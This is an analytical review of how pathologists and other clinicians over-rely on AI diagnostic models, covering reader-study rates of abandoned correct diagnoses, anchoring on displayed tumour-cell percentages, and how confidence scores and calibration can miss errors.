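The most direct control would be a second unassisted read. Each pathologist would read the slides twice without the model and once with it, in random order, with a washout between sessions. Researchers could then measure how often pathologists abandon a correct diagnosis when they see no prediction. If, for example, five of the 34 contradicted diagnoses in the lung trial would have changed anyway on a second unassisted read, the model would account for about seven of the 12 losses, or 21% of the 34.

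The extra read need not double the work. Researchers can run the model before the trial starts to find out which cases it gets wrong. They could then ask for the extra read only on those cases, mixed with enough others that the pathologists cannot guess why they are seeing a case again.

Another option is to record the pathologist's diagnosis immediately before the prediction appears, as Goddard did with general practitioners' prescriptions. But being asked to reconsider can change someone's mind by itself, so some pathologists should be asked to reconsider without seeing a prediction.

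A study outside histopathology partly follows this design. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to judge the cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and basic clinical information. Each clinician assessed 25 patients and chose one of seven categories for each. One to two weeks later, they received the same material again, with their earlier answer and a card showing the model's category and a short rationale. They could then keep or change their answer.

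The clinicians could see their earlier answers, so they could not contradict themselves by accident, as a pathologist can in a crossover study. In 102 assessments, they were initially right and the model was wrong. They switched to the model's category in 24 of these (23.5%), and the published figures imply that they changed about four more of these correct answers to a third category.

Hou and colleagues compare the 23.5% with the 5.1% of correct answers that clinicians changed even though the model agreed with them. They argue that reassessment alone is unlikely to explain the difference. That is reasonable, although the 5.1% probably underestimates the noise, for the same reasons as the 0.5% in the lung trial. All the clinicians also worked unassisted first and then with the model. The researchers call for a trial in which some clinicians review their answers without the model.

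Clinicians were more likely to switch to the model's wrong answer when their own first answer was also wrong. They did so in 33 of the 87 assessments (38%) in which the two had given different wrong answers. The three rates exclude these switches because no correct diagnosis was abandoned, but they are over-reliance under the broader definition.

### The share of wrong predictions drives the headline

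The two studies look very different or rather similar, depending on which rate one reads.

| | Lung slides | Voice recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted reads | 5,264 | 800 |
| Model wrong | 120 (2.3%) | 264 (33%) |
| Model wrong, reader right unassisted | 34 | 102 |
| Overturned correct diagnoses | 12 | 24 |
| Rate per read | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Rate per wrong prediction | 10% | 9% |
| Rate per contradicted diagnosis | 35% | 24% |

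Per read, the clinicians in the voice study abandoned correct answers 13 times as often as the lung pathologists, almost entirely because their model was wrong 14 times as often. When the model contradicted a correct answer, the clinicians were, if anything, less likely than the pathologists to give it up.

The same applies to the ratio of 39 rescued diagnoses to each overturned one in the lung trial. The pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9% of the reads where the model was right and abandoned a correct one in 10% of the reads where it was wrong. These rates are nearly equal, and the ratio is favourable because the model made 43 correct predictions for every wrong one.

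A low rate per read therefore does not carry over to a hospital where the model makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues trained PulmoFoundation for the trial's four questions on slides from Nanfang Hospital, where the pathologists also worked. When they tested the model on surgical specimens from two other hospitals, it was clearly worse at telling primary lung tumours from metastases. Its AUC, which measures how well a model separates two groups (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was lower by 0.09 at one hospital and 0.12 at the other.

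If the model were wrong on 10% of cases instead of 2.3% and nothing else changed, pathologists would abandon about ten correct diagnoses per 1,000 reads instead of about two. Other things probably would change, though, because a weaker model also makes mistakes on easy slides, where more pathologists have a correct diagnosis to lose but also have better grounds for keeping it. Pathologists might also trust the model less after catching a few obvious errors. The rate per contradicted diagnosis applies to other models better than the rate per read does, but it isn't fixed.

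Researchers can also choose how often the advice is wrong. In Goddard's prescribing experiment, 30% of the advice was wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a real product. This makes sense for studying over-reliance, because a trial with few wrong predictions reveals little about how people respond to them. To estimate a rate of 35% to within ten percentage points, a trial like the one at Nanfang would need around 87 contradicted diagnoses instead of 34, and more if the reads are not independent. At the model's natural error rate, that would take nearly 1,700 cases. But once researchers add errors, the rate of overturned diagnoses per read no longer predicts the rate in a hospital. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report for estimates of tumour cell percentage is also hard to compare with either 0.2% or 35% without knowing how often the model was wrong.

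### New errors in two other pathology trials

A study cannot measure over-reliance on a model that makes no mistakes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, ran a crossover study with eight pathologists and a model called BRAVE. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 1.000 on the study's 100 breast biopsies. The pathologists could have copied every prediction without looking at a slide, and the study would have recorded no over-reliance.

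BRAVE's balanced accuracy on 100 frozen sections was 0.955, which suggests four or five wrong predictions. Eight pathologists read the sections, so they would have seen a wrong prediction in about 36 of their 800 reads. With BRAVE's help, they corrected 8.7% of all reads and made new errors in 2.1%, or about 17. If all the new errors happened in those 36 reads, the pathologists made a new error in nearly 50% of the reads where the model was wrong. If they all happened on slides that the model got right, that rate would be zero. Xu and colleagues describe the new errors by what the pathologist got wrong, which doesn't establish where the true rate lies between these limits.

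Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, found a higher rate of overturned correct diagnoses. Four pathologists used LitePath, a compact model, to decide whether 120 lung cancers were primary or metastatic. Across the 480 pairs of reads, 67 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong. Those 21 are 4.4% of pairs, compared with 0.8% for the equivalent question in the PulmoFoundation trial. The two trials and the BRAVE study share a corresponding author, so their findings do not come from three independent groups.

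Cai and colleagues label the 21 losses "AI-induced". By that standard, all 32 losses in the PulmoFoundation trial would be AI-induced, including the 20 in which the model had displayed the right answer. LitePath's prediction in each of the 21 reads is unknown, so 21 is only an upper limit on the number of overturned correct diagnoses.

With LitePath, the pathologists were right in 95% of the reads they had got right alone (389 of 410) and in 96% of those they had got wrong alone (67 of 70). Whether they had been right alone made no visible difference to their accuracy with the model. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the corresponding figures were 99% and 54%, which is closer to what one would expect, since a pathologist who misreads a case once will often misread it again. The LitePath pattern would make sense if the four pathologists had entered whatever the model predicted. In that case, over-reliance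 would explain most of the 21 correct diagnoses lost and many of the 67 errors corrected.

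## How a displayed number pulls a pathologist's estimate

When a pathologist's estimate of a percentage differs from a model's, she can move part of the way towards the model's number, perhaps without noticing, whereas a disagreement about a diagnosis requires her to choose a class. Rosbach and colleagues measured this effect, known as anchoring, in their experiment on tumour cell percentage.

### Why 25% matters

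A tumour sample also contains normal cells, such as immune and connective tissue cells. When a laboratory extracts DNA from the sample to look for a mutation, DNA from the normal cells dilutes the tumour's. If a quarter of the cells are tumour cells, and each carries the mutation on one of its two copies of a gene, one in eight copies of the gene in the sample has the mutation. At lower percentages, the test can miss it. Rosbach and colleagues used 25% as their threshold because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells, though other tests have different minimums.

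Overestimates are usually the more dangerous mistake. Suppose the true figure is 18% and the pathologist reports 29%. The laboratory runs the test, finds no mutation and has no particular reason to doubt the result, which may then decide the patient's treatment. *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology* (Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues, 2019) asked ten experienced pathologists to agree on recommendations, one of which was that a negative result from a sample below the threshold should carry a warning that "a false negative result cannot be excluded". If an overestimate puts the sample above the threshold, nobody will know to add the warning. An underestimate is more likely to lead to an unnecessary second biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*.

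Pathologists are not very good at estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), nine pathologists made this estimate for lung tumour slides, using categories that were mostly ten percentage points wide. The highest and lowest estimates for the same sample were on average 6.3 categories apart. For samples with less than 20% tumour cells, 27 of 72 estimates were above 20%.

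The percentage is hard to estimate partly because it refers to the number of cells, while large tumour cells take up more of the image than small immune cells. Rice reports in *CAP Today* that 28% of 57 laboratories used the wrong definition, comparing areas instead of counting cells. A model that detects individual cells could therefore help.

### Twenty images, estimated twice

Of the 28 participants in the experiment, 25 were pathologists, two were residents and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. The researchers recruited them through their own professional network.

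Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches (small regions of digitised slides) from breast and bowel cancers. In the second round, the screen also showed the model's estimate and two example cells, one the model had classified as tumour and one it had not. Participants could switch on coloured dots that marked every cell the model had detected. In both rounds, they assessed half of the patches under a ten-second countdown.

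The predictions came from a real model, which the researchers trained on one collection of breast cancer images and also used on patches from two others. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 patches and made substantial errors on the rest. Inventing the wrong predictions would have given the researchers more control, but pathologists might react differently to invented errors than to a working model's.

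### More correct calls lost than gained

The participants gave percentages, and the researchers checked afterwards whether each one was on the correct side of 25%. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 67 had crossed the threshold to the model's side. The change corrected a wrong assessment in 29 cases and overturned a correct one in the other 38. The paper reports those 38 cases, 7% of the 560, as its rate of automation bias.

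With the model, participants' average error nevertheless fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. The two results are compatible because most improvements to an estimate don't move it across the 25% cutoff. If the truth is 45% and a pathologist moves from 65% to 53%, her error falls by 12 points, but she would judge the sample to have enough tumour cells on either estimate.

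The 67 crossings don't support Rosbach and colleagues' conclusion that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own assessment. The 560 estimates include those on which the participant and the model were already on the same side of the threshold. The 67 also exclude someone who moves from 65% to 53% because the model's estimate is 40%, even though that person has moved about halfway towards the model's estimate.

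### Measuring how far a person moves

To capture movement of this kind, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advice completely. The weight falls below 0 if she moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if she goes past it. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice.

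Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised form, which always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars remove the sign of a difference, leaving only its size. This makes the measure tidier but harder to interpret, as some invented estimates show.

| Initial | Model | Final | Weight of advice | Normalised reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
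| 20% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | undefined | 0.5 |

In the fifth row, the pathologist moves away from the model's estimate and still gets a reliance of 0.25. In the last row, her first estimate matches the model's, and the formula gives 0.5 however far she then moves from it. Random changes between the two rounds also produce positive values, so the experiment's average of 0.51 doesn't prove that participants typically moved halfway to the model's estimate.

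The researchers' second method was a regression, which estimates how much each of the two earlier numbers contributed to the final one:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own initial estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate + a constant

Suppose the true value is 18%, a pathologist estimates 20% and the model estimates 40%. The formula gives 11 + 17.6, or about 29% before adding the constant. She had correctly judged the sample unsuitable for sequencing, but now she passes it. The next table adds a second invented patch, on which the same weights help her.

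| | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 18% | 45% |
| Own estimate | 20% | 65% |
| Model's estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Final estimate | 29% | 53% |
| Error alone | 2 points | 20 points |
| Error with the model | 11 points | 8 points |

Her average error falls from 11 points to 9.5, but she changes a correct call to an incorrect one on the only patch where the threshold mattered.

A moderate error by the model is enough to overturn a correct assessment near the threshold. With these weights, and leaving out the constant, a pathologist who starts at 20% crosses the 25% threshold once the model's estimate reaches about 32%. If she starts at 10%, the model's estimate has to reach about 45%. For estimates near the threshold, Dufraing and colleagues recommend taking extra care and talking to the molecular laboratory.

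Rosbach and colleagues also fitted the regression separately for cases where the model's estimate was closer to the truth and cases where the participant's own first estimate was closer. The model's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was better and 0.30 when it was worse. Participants seemed to recognise much of the bad advice without being able to ignore it. Even with the lower weight, the pathologist in the example would still be misled, with a final estimate of about 27% after including the regression constant for those cases.

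### Would the weights look different without the model?

The weight of 0.44 may not measure the model's influence as clearly as the paper suggests. A pathologist could ignore the model in the second round and estimate every patch afresh. Her first estimates and the model's would still both help predict her second estimates, because each is an imperfect clue to the true percentage. If the two were equally accurate and she didn't repeat her earlier mistakes, the regression would give them equal weights, even though the model had no effect on her.

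Real pathologists repeat some of their mistakes. Someone who tends to overlook small immune cells will probably overlook them again two weeks later. This raises the weight of the pathologist's own first estimate in the regression and lowers the model's, so the published weights are unlikely to be pure coincidence. But some of the model's 0.44 weight probably arises because the model's estimate and the pathologist's second estimate are both related to the truth.

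The contrast between 0.74 and 0.30 has a similar problem. Suppose the true value is 50%, the pathologist's first estimate was 70% and the model's estimate is 55%, which the researchers would count as good advice. If she looks again and ignores the model, her second estimate will probably be closer to 50%, and therefore closer to 55%, so she would appear to have recognised good advice.

A second unassisted read would have solved most of this. It would also have shown how much of the drop in average error was due to practice, because the assisted round always came second. Without one, the researchers could still add the true percentage to the regression. If the model's number still predicted the final estimate, that result would be much better evidence of anchoring. The participants' data are public, so anyone could try this.

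Even so, some of the pull is probably real. *National digital pathology projects in Switzerland* describes a study in which 69 participants estimated the tumour cell fraction on ten images of bowel cancer, first alone and then with an algorithm's result laid over the image. Their estimates varied significantly less with the overlay. They would have had little reason to converge if they had ignored it, although the assisted estimates again came second, so practice may have contributed.

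### When it is sensible to move halfway

Even a strong pull isn't necessarily irrational. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of the two will be more accurate in the long run than either alone. More generally, if neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

w = s²(own) ÷ (s²(own) + s²(model))

where s is the typical size of each one's errors. When the two are equal, w is 0.5. If the pathologist typically misses by 10 points and the model by 20, w is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. In the example with estimates of 20% and 40%, she should then settle on 24%, which keeps her just below the threshold.

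Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved their estimates only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, so most people probably give advice too little weight. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved an average of 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate (a weight of advice of 0.54).

By this standard, the participants' average behaviour was reasonable. The model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's own in 297 cases and further away in 234, so someone who knew nothing else about either would have been right to give them similar weights. The errors of people and models may also be fairly independent in this task. In *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a Japanese study, an expert committee's estimates agreed moderately well with those of local pathologists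 (0.588, where 1 is perfect agreement) and with an algorithm's (0.652). The algorithm's estimates agreed less with the local pathologists' (0.465), as one would expect if the two made different mistakes.

Moving halfway towards the model's estimate is sensible on average but can be wrong for a particular patch. The model in the experiment was very accurate on about half of the patches and poor on many others, so the ideal weight on its estimate was close to 1 for some patches and close to 0 for others. A pathologist who always moves halfway gives too little weight to the accurate estimates and too much to the poor ones. She can do better only if she can tell them apart, for example by checking whether the coloured dots mark immune cells as tumour.

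The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally serious, but they aren't when the laboratory has to decide whether to trust a negative test. If one estimate is 20% and the other 40%, the average of 30% hides the most useful information, which is that the two disagree about whether the sample is adequate. It would be better to look again, or to tell the laboratory about the doubt, than to report only the 30%.

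### Ten seconds per patch

Pathologists rarely have as much time as they would like, and Rosbach and colleagues expected hurried participants to rely on the model more. They set the countdown at ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average time per image. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still enter a late answer, but without a clear view of the tissue.

Pathologists abandoned correct assessments equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assisted estimates (7%) in each condition. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe.

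That conclusion rests on two groups of 19 cases, and the errors within each group varied widely. If the 38 cases are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a gap of 8.4 points could easily be chance. The researchers did not run a significance test on these cases.

The evidence for greater reliance under time pressure is somewhat stronger. Across all assisted estimates, average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), and the model's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), gives nearly the same averages and also reports reliance in the overturned cases, which was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

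However, hurried estimates are also less consistent. When participants worked alone, their errors were larger under the countdown. Inconsistency tends to raise the normalised measure, which counts movement in every direction, and makes the first estimate a worse predictor of the second in the regression. Part of the apparent increase in reliance may therefore be carelessness unrelated to the model.

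In the same data, participants who had the model and ten seconds were off by 12.2 points on average, while those with no model and no time limit were off by 13.6. If practice doesn't explain the difference, a rushed pathologist with a mediocre model may estimate tumour cell percentage at least as well as an unhurried one without it.

A countdown poorly reproduces the time pressure of a busy day, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. In a hospital, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, and a pathologist can get through the easy ones quickly to spend more time on a difficult one. A fixed limit per image discourages this. She may also be tired by the end of the afternoon, which an experiment with 20 small images per round doesn't reproduce.

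### When the model repeats the reader's mistake

A model can also do harm by agreeing with a pathologist who is wrong. If the true figure is 18%, she estimates 30% and the model estimates 35%, the case doesn't count towards the 7%. But the model's estimate gives her a reason not to look again, as she might have done if the model had disagreed with her.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines this effect, which it calls false confirmation, using data from the same experiment. The analysis covers cases in which the participant's estimate was more than five points off both with and without the model. In 78 of these, the model's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, the model's estimate was more than 15 points from the participant's first estimate.

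| | Model close to the reader's wrong estimate | Model far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of model's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence in the final answer (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues take the higher weight of 0.60 as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The difference between the two weights is too uncertain to support this, because the standard error of the 0.60 is 0.17, as large as the difference itself. The standard error is large partly because it is hard to tell which of two numbers someone followed when they are close together. If a pathologist's own estimate was 30%, the model's was 35% and her final answer was 33%, a small random variation in her judgment could explain the whole change.

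Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, contrary to their expectation. They measured this bias by how strongly the distance between the final estimate and the model's grew with the distance between the first estimate and the model's. This figure fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. But if a pathologist moves a fixed share of the way towards any advice, the figure is the share she didn't move, so the fall would mean that she moved 44% of the way instead of 35%. The result may therefore only reflect the increase in reliance under time pressure, and the researchers themselves suggest that stronger automation bias might explain it.

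The difference in confidence may matter more, because a pathologist who feels sure of a wrong estimate is less likely to recount the cells or ask a colleague. But it doesn't show that the model's agreement made anyone more confident, because the two columns contain different cases. The patches on which people and the model made similar errors may have looked easy from the start. The participants also rated their confidence when they worked alone, so comparing each person's two ratings for the same patch would be a better test.

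## How a confidence score is computed and what it can miss

A confidence score is meant to help a pathologist tell a model's good predictions from its poor ones. The software in the French laryngeal study calculates the score entirely from the model's own output, which limits the kinds of error the score can reveal.

### From four risks to one percentage

The laryngeal model cuts a slide into small tiles, gives more weight to those that seem most important for the diagnosis, and outputs four numbers, one for each diagnostic class. Lubrano and colleagues, who designed the score, call these numbers risks. Each is an estimate of how bad it would be to choose that class, and the model predicts the class with the lowest risk.

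The severity score for each mistake comes from a table that a panel of experts drew up for a competition on cervical biopsies. Confusing normal tissue with low-grade dysplasia scores 0.1, confusing high-grade dysplasia with carcinoma scores 0.3, and confusing normal tissue with carcinoma scores 1.0. The scores are the same in both directions, so missing a carcinoma counts no more than diagnosing one in normal tissue. Training pushes the risk of the correct class down and the other risks up. It doesn't penalize risks that overshoot the values in the table, so they can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

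To get from the risks to the score, the software first reverses their signs, so that the lowest risk becomes the highest number. It then applies a function called softmax, which turns the four numbers into positive ones that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(−rᵢ) ÷ [exp(−r₁) + exp(−r₂) + exp(−r₃) + exp(−r₄)]

Here r is a risk and p is the resulting probability. The confidence score is the highest probability minus the second highest. The table shows the calculation for two invented slides.

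| | Non-dysplastic | Low-grade | High-grade | Carcinoma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide A: risk | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | |
| exp(−risk) | 0.050 | 0.223 | 0.819 | 0.082 | |
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.07 | **0.51** |
| Slide B: risk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | |
| exp(−risk) | 0.407 | 0.607 | 0.741 | 0.247 | |
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.12 | **0.07** |

The model predicts high-grade dysplasia for both slides. For slide A, the screen would show a confidence score of 51%, just above the 50% threshold, and label the confidence high. For slide B, it would show 7% and label the confidence low. A pathologist who hasn't read the guide carefully might think 51% means the prediction for slide A is about as likely to be wrong as right, although the model gives its chosen class a probability of 70%.

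These numbers may not match the actual probability of each class. If the risks for slide A were all twice as large, the model would rank the four classes in the same order, but the score would be 0.85. If they were half as large, it would be 0.23. The scale of the risks depends on how the network was trained, and softmax does not ensure that this scale matches how often the model is right.

### Testing the score on 128 slides

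Lubrano and colleagues tested the score by splitting their 128 test slides at the median score. The model's average AUC for separating each class from the rest was 0.941 in the high-scoring half and 0.770 in the low-scoring half. The score therefore helps identify which predictions to doubt.

The result for cancer looks even better. Among slides that the model predicted were not carcinoma, none in the high-scoring half had a carcinoma, compared with 8% in the low-scoring half. The published confidence interval for the high-scoring half runs from 100% to 100%, but only because the researchers estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same slides, none of which contained a missed cancer. That half had at most 64 slides, so the true miss rate could still be several per cent.

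The score succeeds partly because it is higher for the easier classes than for the two grades of dysplasia, which pathologists already know are difficult. It averaged 0.89 for carcinoma and 0.74 for benign tissue, but 0.66 for high-grade and 0.42 for low-grade dysplasia. A more useful measure would be how well the score separates right from wrong predictions among slides the model assigned to the same class.

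The published figures may also slightly overstate how well the score performs. One advantage of the score is that it needs only a single trained model, but the researchers tested it on the averaged outputs of five training runs. Averaging usually makes predictions steadier, so a single model in a hospital might do a little worse.

### Other ways to measure a model's uncertainty

The simplest alternative is the highest class probability, which is 0.70 for slide A and 0.37 for slide B. It ignores how close the second most likely class is. If the leading class has a probability of 0.50, the second could have 0.49 or 0.17, and only the margin distinguishes these cases. Lubrano and colleagues didn't compare their score with this measure, so it is unclear how much the subtraction helps. They did test the raw risks without softmax, which worked nearly as well.

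Repeated sampling measures how much the answer varies when the network changes slightly. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the same slide many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. A deep ensemble compares the answers of several networks that start from different random values and train separately. In either method, a wide spread of answers means low confidence. Lubrano and colleagues used 50 runs for dropout and five networks for the ensemble.

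| Measure | AUC, low-confidence half | AUC, high-confidence half |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between top two classes | 0.770 | 0.941 |
| Raw risk | 0.797 | 0.934 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.790 | 0.928 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.842 | 0.884 |

Dropout did badly here. When the researchers discarded the slides it marked as most uncertain, the model's performance on the rest at first improved no more than if they had discarded slides at random. The other three methods performed too similarly to rank on 128 slides, but the margin takes less computation than an ensemble, which matters with images this large. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) identifies the need for repeated runs as the main obstacle to using dropout and ensembles on whole slides.

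Recent ensembles combine foundation models, which are large models trained on many slides and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) leave several such models unchanged, train them to work together, and use their consensus as the measure of confidence. They report that this measure accurately flags likely failures on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of slides.

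Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Foundation Models Disagree*, check whether the models agree on the diagnosis and on the evidence in each part of the slide. They measure agreement on the evidence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If one model gives cancer a probability of 95% and another gives it 5%, their average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%. But the divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.71 in the first case and zero in the second, so it distinguishes disagreement between models from uncertainty they share. On seven classification tasks, the method was better calibrated and detected more of its own errors than the best single model or a plain average of several.

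Agreement between models is still weak evidence if they all learned from similar slides, because they can then make the same mistake. The pathologists and the model in the lung trial also tended to get the same cases wrong.

A conformal prediction set is a list of diagnoses instead of a number. To build one, researchers run the model on slides with known diagnoses and find a cut-off that the model's probability for the correct diagnosis nearly always reaches. The list for a new slide then includes every diagnosis whose probability reaches that cut-off. If the cut-off for 90% coverage were 0.15, the list for slide A would contain low-grade and high-grade dysplasia, and the list for slide B would also include non-dysplastic tissue. In the long run, at least 90% of the lists will contain the correct diagnosis, provided that new slides resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. Because that guarantee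 is an average over all slides, the method could reach 90% while leaving carcinoma off the list for far more than 10% of carcinomas, unless the researchers set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis.

### Ranking errors and being calibrated

A confidence score can rank predictions well by reliability and still be far too high or too low. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The next table shows two invented scores for the same 300 predictions, with 100 in each row.

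| Predictions | Actually right | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain 100 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Middle 100 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Most certain 100 | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Both scores rank the predictions identically, so any test of ranking would give them the same result, but only the first is calibrated. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which is zero for the first score and about 17 percentage points for the second. A pathologist who sees 90% from the second score would have good reason to defer to the model, but the model would be wrong four times in ten.

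A confidence score can also be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which slides to check. The laryngeal model was right on 64% of the slides in the reader study, so a score of 64% next to every prediction would have been perfectly calibrated on those slides, but it would not have distinguished the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

Lubrano and colleagues tested how well their score ranks predictions, but not whether it is calibrated. Because the score is a margin, it needs a conversion table before anyone can check its calibration. A hospital could fairly easily make this table from a few hundred slides with known diagnoses. Pathologists could then see how often predictions scoring around 50% or 90% had turned out to be right.

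Ranking predictions well by certainty doesn't guarantee few confident errors either, as a study outside histopathology shows. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) compared several uncertainty measures on health data such as diet, smoking and genetic risk. For lung cancer, the paper's new measure ranked a wrong prediction as less certain than a right one about 84% of the time, compared with 81% for entropy, a standard measure. Of the predictions each measure marked as most certain, 0.8% were wrong for the new measure and 2.6% for entropy. For colorectal cancer, the two measures tied at 81%, but 1.6% of the new measure's most certain predictions were wrong and none of entropy's were. All these error rates are low partly because few participants had cancer.

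### Confident errors on unfamiliar slides

A model's scores can change completely when the slides come from somewhere else. In *Weakly supervised deep learning for cutaneous squamous and basal cell carcinoma*, Petzold, Wessely and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Erlangen to tell two common skin cancers apart. It made no mistakes on 84 test slides from their own hospital and gave the correct class a probability above 95% on all but one.

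They then tried the model on 200 slides from the public COBRA collection, half showing basal cell carcinoma and half squamous cell carcinoma. The AUC was still 0.923, so the model usually gave squamous cell carcinomas a higher squamous probability than it gave basal cell carcinomas. But nearly all the squamous probabilities had shifted upwards.

| Cut-off for calling a slide squamous | Squamous carcinomas recognised | Basal cell carcinomas recognised | Accuracy |
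|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 52% |
| 0.998 | 79 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 86.5% |

With the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the model was barely better than chance. Petzold and colleagues recovered most of its accuracy by raising the cut-off to 0.998, but they chose that value on the same 200 slides, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Even with the higher cut-off, the model misclassified six basal cell carcinomas as squamous. It had given each a squamous probability of at least 99.8%, which would be a score above 99% on the laryngeal study's scale, so a warning based on low confidence would not have caught them.

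The researchers suggest two likely causes. COBRA probably includes subtypes that were missing from the training slides, and its image files are heavily compressed, at about 60 megabytes each compared with 2 gigabytes in Erlangen. They didn't test the two causes separately. The training slides also excluded unclear cases and cases on which the pathologists disagreed. This may have contributed, because it gave the model little opportunity to learn what an uncertain case looks like.

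A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on local slides. This can make extreme probabilities less extreme, but it never changes which class scores highest, so in COBRA it would have left the accuracy at 52%. The cut-off also has to change, and the right change may differ between hospitals. On ten slides from a Queensland collection, the best cut-off was 0.27. Ten slides are far too few to set a cut-off, but this one is on the opposite side of 0.5 from COBRA's.

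The laryngeal model's average AUC was 0.886 on 87 slides from a second Paris hospital, compared with 0.878 at its developers' own hospital. But the skin model's AUC on COBRA was high too. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't show whether a score of 50% still means the same thing at the second Paris hospital.

Rare diseases cause a different problem. The four laryngeal probabilities always add up to 1, so a slide showing a lymphoma, for which the model has no class, will still get one of the four diagnoses, possibly with a high score. Softmax also discards the overall level of the risks, which might have helped to flag such a slide. If all four risks for slide A were higher by 7, at 10.0, 8.5, 7.2 and 9.5, every class would look like a bad choice, but the score would still be 0.51 because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the risks. Lubrano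 and colleagues didn't test whether the raw risks rise in this way on unfamiliar tissue.

Other methods try to detect unfamiliar slides directly. One compares the features the model extracts from a new slide with those of its training slides, and raises a warning if they differ too much. Wang and colleagues use a second network that tries to reconstruct the input from the model's compressed version of it, assuming that the reconstruction will be poor for anything unlike the training data. Their tests included photographs of blood cells from another source, but no tissue sections. Such a warning would complement a confidence score, because a familiar slide can be borderline and an unfamiliar one can appear clear-cut.

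A wrong prediction can also get a high score on an ordinary slide if the cancer occupies only a small part of it. If the model gives little weight to the tiles that contain the cancer, it bases its prediction on the normal tissue around them, which may look unambiguous. A score calculated from the slide cannot show whether the surgeon's forceps missed the tumour.

### One margin, different doubts

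When a score is low, the pathologist will want to know what the model's alternative was. The margin alone doesn't identify it, as three more invented slides show.

| Slide | Non-dysplastic | Low-grade | High-grade | Carcinoma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Slides C, D and E would all appear on the screen as 7%, low. For slide C, the doubt is between normal tissue and low-grade dysplasia, which hardly matters to the patient, but for slide D it is about whether the patient has invasive cancer. Slide E is the most alarming, because the screen would show "non-dysplastic" even though carcinoma scored almost as high.

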